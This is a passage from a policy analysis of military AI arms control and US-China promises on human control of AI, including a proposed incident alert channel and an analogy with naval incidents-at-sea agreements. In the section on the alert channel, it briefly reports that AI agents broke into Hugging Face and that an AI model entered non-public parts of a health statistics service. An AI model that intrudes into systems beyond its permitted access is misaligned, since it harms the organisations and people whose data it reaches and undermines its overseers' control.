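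The declaration has done little to restrain the United States, which wrote it. Rigorous testing is one of its ten measures, yet Hegseth has since cut back the Pentagon's oversight of testing. Horowitz and Kahn also describe helping other countries build expertise under the declaration as something the United States did in the past. A norm that depends on one government's support can weaken after an election in that country.

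Making a norm binding would not necessarily solve this. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions already requires its more than 170 member states to check whether each new weapon is lawful. Only a small minority are known to have a formal procedure for doing so, though some of the others buy few weapons or rely on the seller's review.

### The case for a treaty

Supporters of a treaty want binding rules before autonomous weapons become too common to restrict. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, proposes to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that directly target people. States could keep other autonomous weapons, subject to restrictions, according to Anews. A treaty would also be harder to drop than a declaration, because a government has to withdraw openly and usually has to give notice.

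Their frustration with the present talks is understandable. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, pointed out in November that states had agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, urged governments to seek a procedural way forward if consensus failed. One possibility is to negotiate outside the convention, as supporters of a landmine ban did in the 1990s. They got their treaty in 1997, but the United States, China and Russia never joined it, and in 2025 five members that border Russia announced that they would leave.

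Critics also doubt that anyone could verify a treaty on autonomous weapons. Two physicists, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposed a partial answer in 2013. Each weapon would record its sensor data and its operator's orders. The state would keep the recording secret but hand over a short digital fingerprint of it, a code that would no longer match if anyone altered the recording. After a suspicious attack, inspectors could ask for the recording of that attack alone and check it against the fingerprint.

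This would make it hard to invent a human decision afterwards. It would not reveal weapons that a state never declared or show whether the operator had given the target any thought. States would also have to hand over recordings from a war they may still be fighting. Supporters can fairly reply that much of the law of war has no inspectors either, and governments still train their soldiers to follow it. But a treaty would then depend on many of the same pressures as a non-binding norm, at least until states accepted inspections.

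### Cooperation led by middle powers

Horowitz and Kahn worry that diplomats at the UN talks may concentrate on restrictions, when armed forces already use AI and most want to know how to use it safely. If so, the rules may lose touch with how the systems work, while countries deploy AI under a patchwork of policies, or none, and learn little from each other.

Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to lead. The Netherlands started the REAIM summits, South Korea and Singapore hosted the second, and Spain hosted the third. They say these countries should keep inviting the United States and China but should not worry much about whether they take part. The summits could help smaller armed forces learn to test and use AI, and take over some of the training that the United States used to organise under its declaration. Governments could also agree on confidence-building measures, which are voluntary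 steps that make their military AI less opaque to each other.

One objection is that middle powers can't restrain the countries with the most powerful systems. Hiebert, who also favours this approach, accepts that the great powers are unlikely to give up a useful technology. He wants middle powers to preserve a code of conduct until the great powers come to see its value. That could take a long time, and an accident might change their minds.

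Middle powers have some influence because they buy weapons. If several of them refused to buy targeting software without evidence of certain tests, American companies would have a commercial reason to run those tests, and the US military would probably benefit too. This would have much less effect on software that the Pentagon or the PLA develops for itself and never exports.

For those who want a ban, this cooperation may even do harm, because it could make autonomous weapons look respectable and give governments an excuse to postpone a treaty. Horowitz and Kahn see the summits as a bridge between the UN talks and military practice. A country can take part in both. The Netherlands, for example, hosted the first summit and chaired the group that agreed on the September text.

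### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject any agreed limits between the United States and China. They expect China to cheat, and argue that American courts and officials would enforce an agreement at home while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody enforced it in China. They also think China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it would gain from any rule that slowed everyone else down.

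The argument about verification also applies beyond drones. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot see whether an AI model is being used to write a legal brief or draft a cyberattack. Dodge and Hochberg add that a country that obeys a treaty may stop learning about the forbidden technology while a country that cheats keeps learning.

They want the United States to develop AI as fast as it can and deny China and its partners chips, chipmaking machines, software and skilled people, rather than negotiate. They cite estimates that the West's control over these supplies could last five to ten years.

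Dodge and Hochberg's doubts about verifying limits on models are reasonable, and few supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would claim that inspectors could check all military software. But their historical examples do not all support the same conclusion. Germany broke the limits of the Versailles Treaty in the 1920s and 1930s, and they themselves say that the other countries knew about it. Those countries lacked the will to respond, so neither better inspections nor the absence of a treaty would have helped.

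The alternative also has a verification problem. Dodge and Hochberg admit that smugglers have allegedly disguised the destination of servers with restricted chips, and that Chinese organisations have sought access to such chips through cloud services. To stop this, the United States would have to know where the chips are and who is using them. The same information would help to check an agreement on very large computing projects. It would be less useful for an agreement on targeting, because knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is calculating, and a drone needs only a small chip.

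China's behaviour only partly fits Dodge and Hochberg's account. China declined to sign the Seoul text, even though the United States had endorsed it and nobody would have enforced it in China. If Beijing saw agreed limits mainly as a way to constrain the United States, it had good reason to sign. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that China prefers to write the rules itself, since it proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. But then China would be avoiding other countries' rules for much the same reason as the United States does.

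## What have the United States and China agreed on military AI?

Neither the United States nor China signed the latest summit text on military AI, but they have made a few short promises directly to each other. The evidence for the broadest promise is largely what the American treasury secretary said in a television interview.

After leaders meet, each government usually publishes its own summary of the conversation, called a readout. Diplomats probably negotiated any sentence that appears in both readouts. When only one readout includes a point, the other government may have listened without accepting it.

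### Human control of nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both governments included the point in their readouts. Official talks on AI in Geneva six months earlier had ended without a joint statement.

Neither side gave up anything it is known to have wanted. The United States had already made this promise on its own in 2022, and Chinese leaders have traditionally kept nuclear weapons under tight central control. *Can China and the US Find Common Ground*, published in The Diplomat in July 2024, argued that the earlier American promise made a deal less attractive to China, because Washington seemed to be coaxing Beijing into something Washington had already decided to do. China still agreed four months later. Its earlier reluctance may have been more about giving Washington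 an easy success than about the commitment itself.

The sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons, so a leader who ordered a launch because of a false alarm from AI software would not break the promise. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) suggested that Trump and Xi bring in other nuclear powers and have their governments work out how to implement and verify the promise. Britain and France have made similar statements, so Russia would be the most important addition.

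### The September 2026 summit

Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and agreed with Xi Jinping to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). "Strategic stability" is a term from nuclear policy, but the two presidents applied it to their countries' relations as a whole, including trade.

Trade negotiators then took up AI. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in a single sentence at the end. The American side proposed a regular dialogue for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent named runaway AI agents and non-state actors among the risks to discuss, according to now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

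Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) compares the two governments' readouts. China's also included the statement that "AI must be kept under human control", which she sees as an echo of the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons.

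The two governments used different names for the dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had chosen that term, while China's foreign ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The discrepancy is small, but it is a reason to be careful when one government describes what both have agreed.

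The summit also produced a plan for the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to China's readout, as reported by CBS News. That plan is not specifically about AI. Two economic officials, Bessent and He, lead the AI dialogue, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* places the preparations within the trade consultations. Neither man commands any weapons, so a promise about military operations would have to reach the Pentagon and China's Central Military Commission, which runs the PLA, before it could change how either side fights.

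### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, for about an hour. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times quoted him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

The Chinese version is vaguer. Xi told Trump that the two countries should cooperate to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A longer summary of the readout in HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* adds a call for better communication and coordination, but its passage on AI does not mention armed forces.

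| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for incidents | Dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents; AI must stay under human control |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No autonomy for "major military actions" (Bessent's interview) | The two countries should ensure that AI stays under human control |

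Bessent described an agreement between two leaders about their armed forces, while Xinhua described a proposal from Xi about AI in general. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that Washington had not published its own readout by the day after the meeting. Bessent's interview is therefore the main American source.

Both accounts could be true if Xi accepted the military point in person and his officials left it out of the readout. Or Bessent may have read too much into a general remark, since China had said almost the same thing in September without anyone claiming a military agreement. Until China confirms it or a joint text appears, the Shenzhen understanding is best treated as an American claim that is consistent with the Chinese readout but has a weaker basis than the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons.

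The two presidents did not agree on rules for AI more broadly. On the day they met, Trump rejected global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### What do "major" and "involved" mean?

Even if Bessent's account is exact, the promise is hard to apply. As he describes it, humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but the ban on autonomy covers only major actions. An invasion is obviously major, a swarm of drones searching for air defences might be, and a ship's gun shooting down a single aircraft probably isn't.

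Yet a small automatic action could start a war. CNAS (2022), an American think tank, noted that nuclear command in both countries requires a human decision, while ships' defensive systems, which could play a part in a naval confrontation, do not. A promise limited to major actions would not cover those systems.

"Involved" is even looser. It covers both an officer who studies and approves each target and one who sends 1,000 drones into an area and lets the software pick the targets. Bessent also phrased the rule as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Armies rarely launch major operations without anyone's order, so on this reading the promise would forbid almost nothing they do today. The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons is stricter, requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment".

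American and Chinese specialists have known for years that they use such words differently. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought them together for unofficial talks since 2019. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the two teams decided to write parallel lists of definitions so that each could see what the other meant. By October 2025 they still had not agreed on a common glossary, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025). The Chinese specialists had begun to spell out what "meaningful human control" requires, but the phrase was missing from the American vocabulary.

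The difference may persist at the official level. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted to keep "human judgment" in command of AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's readouts refer to human control. A commander can exercise judgement in releasing a weapon that nobody can call back, but it is doubtful whether he still controls it.

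In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* paired an American and a Chinese author, who each considered steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Such authors can try out definitions without committing their governments, so this is a sensible place to start, although no armed force has to follow what they write.

Outsiders could not easily tell whether either country was keeping the Shenzhen promise. After a disputed attack, both would say that a human had given the order, and drone wreckage would seldom prove otherwise. UDN reported that the next official dialogue would take place on 27 November. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the promise would work.

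### Would an alert channel help?

The incident channel is more concrete. Bessent said it would let each government alert the other directly to serious incidents. He also said he expected the two sides to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release.

A warning helps most if it arrives before the other side has found the problem. Suppose Chinese investigators discover an American AI agent in a power company's network and think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They believe Washington would send a warning in 80% of accidents and a false warning in 20% of deliberate attacks, to cover them up. If a warning has already arrived, their estimate of the chance that it was an accident rises from 50% to 80%.

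If no warning has arrived, the chance of an accident falls to 20%. A channel therefore makes silence more suspicious. That could be dangerous, because a government can only report what it knows, and OpenAI needed about a week to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents.

According to EconoTimes, the governments have not said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report or what the other side should do after an alert. It also reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, though the company found no sign that it had seen individual patients' records. If each country had to report every intrusion of that kind, serious alerts might get lost among minor ones. A higher threshold for reporting could let the country responsible keep quiet about an incident that it considered trivial but the victim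 found alarming.

### How two navies learned to avoid collisions

Lonergan regards these deals as confidence-building measures, which are meant to make rivals more transparent to each other. She does not count them as arms control because they would not slow AI development in either country, change the balance of power, or provide for verification or enforcement. But they might reduce tension and the risk of accidental escalation. She thinks the Cold War offers some guidance, although both the politics and the technology are different now.

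The best-known model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972. Their warships and aircraft had been harassing each other for years. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

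The agreement set rules for how captains and pilots should behave when they met. Ships had to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and stop pretending to attack by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Pilots had to approach ships carefully and not perform aerobatics over them. Each side had to give notice of dangerous exercises on the high seas. The two navies reported incidents to each other through the naval attachés at their embassies and met every year to review complaints.

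It was a formal agreement between governments, so it went further than a voluntary measure, but it did not limit the number of ships or weapons. American officials reported far fewer serious incidents afterwards. The yearly meetings continued even after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979.

The deal succeeded largely because it served both navies. A collision could kill sailors on either ship, captains gained little from harassment, and anyone on the bridge could see whether a gun was pointed at them. It worked less well where the two governments disagreed about whose ships could enter an area. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

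China and the United States have had similar arrangements since 1998, with mixed results. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials have sometimes found it more useful to refuse calls, to show displeasure, than to answer them. Some have compared such safeguards to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed, because they could lead American forces to take more risks near China's coast.

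### An incidents agreement for machines

Horowitz recommends an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems. One is clearly needed in the Pacific, where both militaries want many more uncrewed boats and aircraft. In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines while the crew of the drone's American survey ship watched. China returned it five days later. The drone was unarmed and nobody was hurt, but the two countries disagreed about whether China had any right to take it.

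Such an agreement could copy several of the 1972 rules. Each side could mark its uncrewed boats, prohibit simulated attacks with them, announce exercises with large swarms and name an officer who can recall a vehicle. The officers who operate the systems could meet every year to discuss close calls.

Other rules would need more work, because the 1972 agreement relied on captains' judgement. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed distances between ships, but the Americans refused because they preferred to leave room for that judgement. Rules for software would have to be closer to the Soviet proposal. Suppose American boats are programmed to stay 500 metres from any unfamiliar vessel, and Chinese boats are programmed to approach to 300 metres for inspection. If both follow their instructions, the Chinese boat will keep chasing the American one.

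There would also be little time for a phone call, since two boats approaching each other at 30 knots each cover the last 500 metres in about 16 seconds. The rules would have to be in the software before the boats met, and the incident channel could only help calm things down afterwards. CNAS (2021) describes a more general fear that fighting could become too fast for people to control, which Chinese scholars call a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call "hyperwar".

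Breaches would be harder to judge than in 1972. A sailor could photograph a gun pointed at his ship, but a photograph of a drone that came too close doesn't show whether an operator steered it, the software made a mistake or somebody had removed the limit. The distance is still visible, so a rule about how close a machine may come is easier to check than one about how much a human was involved. It also wouldn't require either side to show the other its code.

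### Self-interest or a new norm?

So far, self-interest explains these deals well. Neither government wants software to start a nuclear war, and both want to hear about accidents. Lonergan notes that China also fears AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, which gives it another reason to insist on human control. By Bessent's account, the United States promised less in Shenzhen than the Pentagon's directive already requires.

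The promise may also have been useful in other negotiations. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An economist quoted in the newspaper's Bloomberg report thought China's main aim was to prevent further controls by staying friendly with Trump. A friendly sentence about AI would have required no concession from Xi. Trump, whose party had just lost ground in the midterm elections, would have benefited from a success abroad.

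The chip controls do not prove the promise is empty, because they limit what China can build, while the promise concerns how each side uses what it has. The Soviet Union and the United States kept enlarging and modernising their fleets after 1972 but still told their captains not to aim guns at each other. Bessent made a similar distinction when he said that the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition".

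There are some early signs that human control is becoming a norm. The idea has survived the change from Biden to Trump, who has reversed much of Biden's AI policy. If Bessent is right, it has also spread from nuclear weapons to other major operations. He announced the promise on television as an achievement of the president's trip, which made it somewhat more embarrassing to break. Congress, allies and journalists can now ask the Pentagon who was involved in an attack.

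But breaking a promise embarrasses a government only if people have heard of the promise. People in China who rely on the readout know only that AI should remain under human control. If the PLA let drones choose their own targets in a battle, Beijing could say that it had never agreed to anything about "major military actions". Washington could also deny breaking the promise, because the wording is vague enough that it could call almost any attack minor.

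The two explanations predict the same behaviour as long as keeping the promise is cheap. They differ when it becomes expensive:

| Situation | Self-interest alone | A norm |
|---|---|---|
| A commander would win time by removing the human | The force removes the human and calls the action minor | The force keeps the human and accepts the delay |
| The rival seems to break the promise | The state drops its own limit if that brings an advantage | The state protests publicly and appeals to the promise |
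| Its own forces break the promise | The state hides the breach, or denies that the promise applied | The state admits a failure, explains it and changes procedures |
| A new government takes office | It keeps the limit only if it suits its plans | It treats the limit as settled, even if it dislikes it |

No single row would be conclusive. A state that drops its limit after a breach might be following a norm of reciprocity, and one that admits a failure might only want to avoid retaliation. The first row would be the most convincing evidence, but outsiders would probably learn of the choice it describes only from a leak, an inquiry or an archive.

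Evidence that the promise matters would be easier to find in peacetime orders. If it does matter, the Pentagon and the PLA should turn it into instructions that define a major action and specify which officer must approve it. The rules for the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command will be an early test. The PLA's procurement notices might show whether it asks suppliers for a way to record human approval. It would be stronger evidence if either country delayed or redesigned a programme to keep the promise.

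Sun Chenghao, a security specialist at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that the value of the summits depends on whether they produce arrangements that work without the presidents. By that standard, an alert channel with a duty officer on each side would be worth more than another statement about human control. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. If both readouts then included the same sentence on military AI, Beijing could no longer say that the promise existed only in Bessent's interview.
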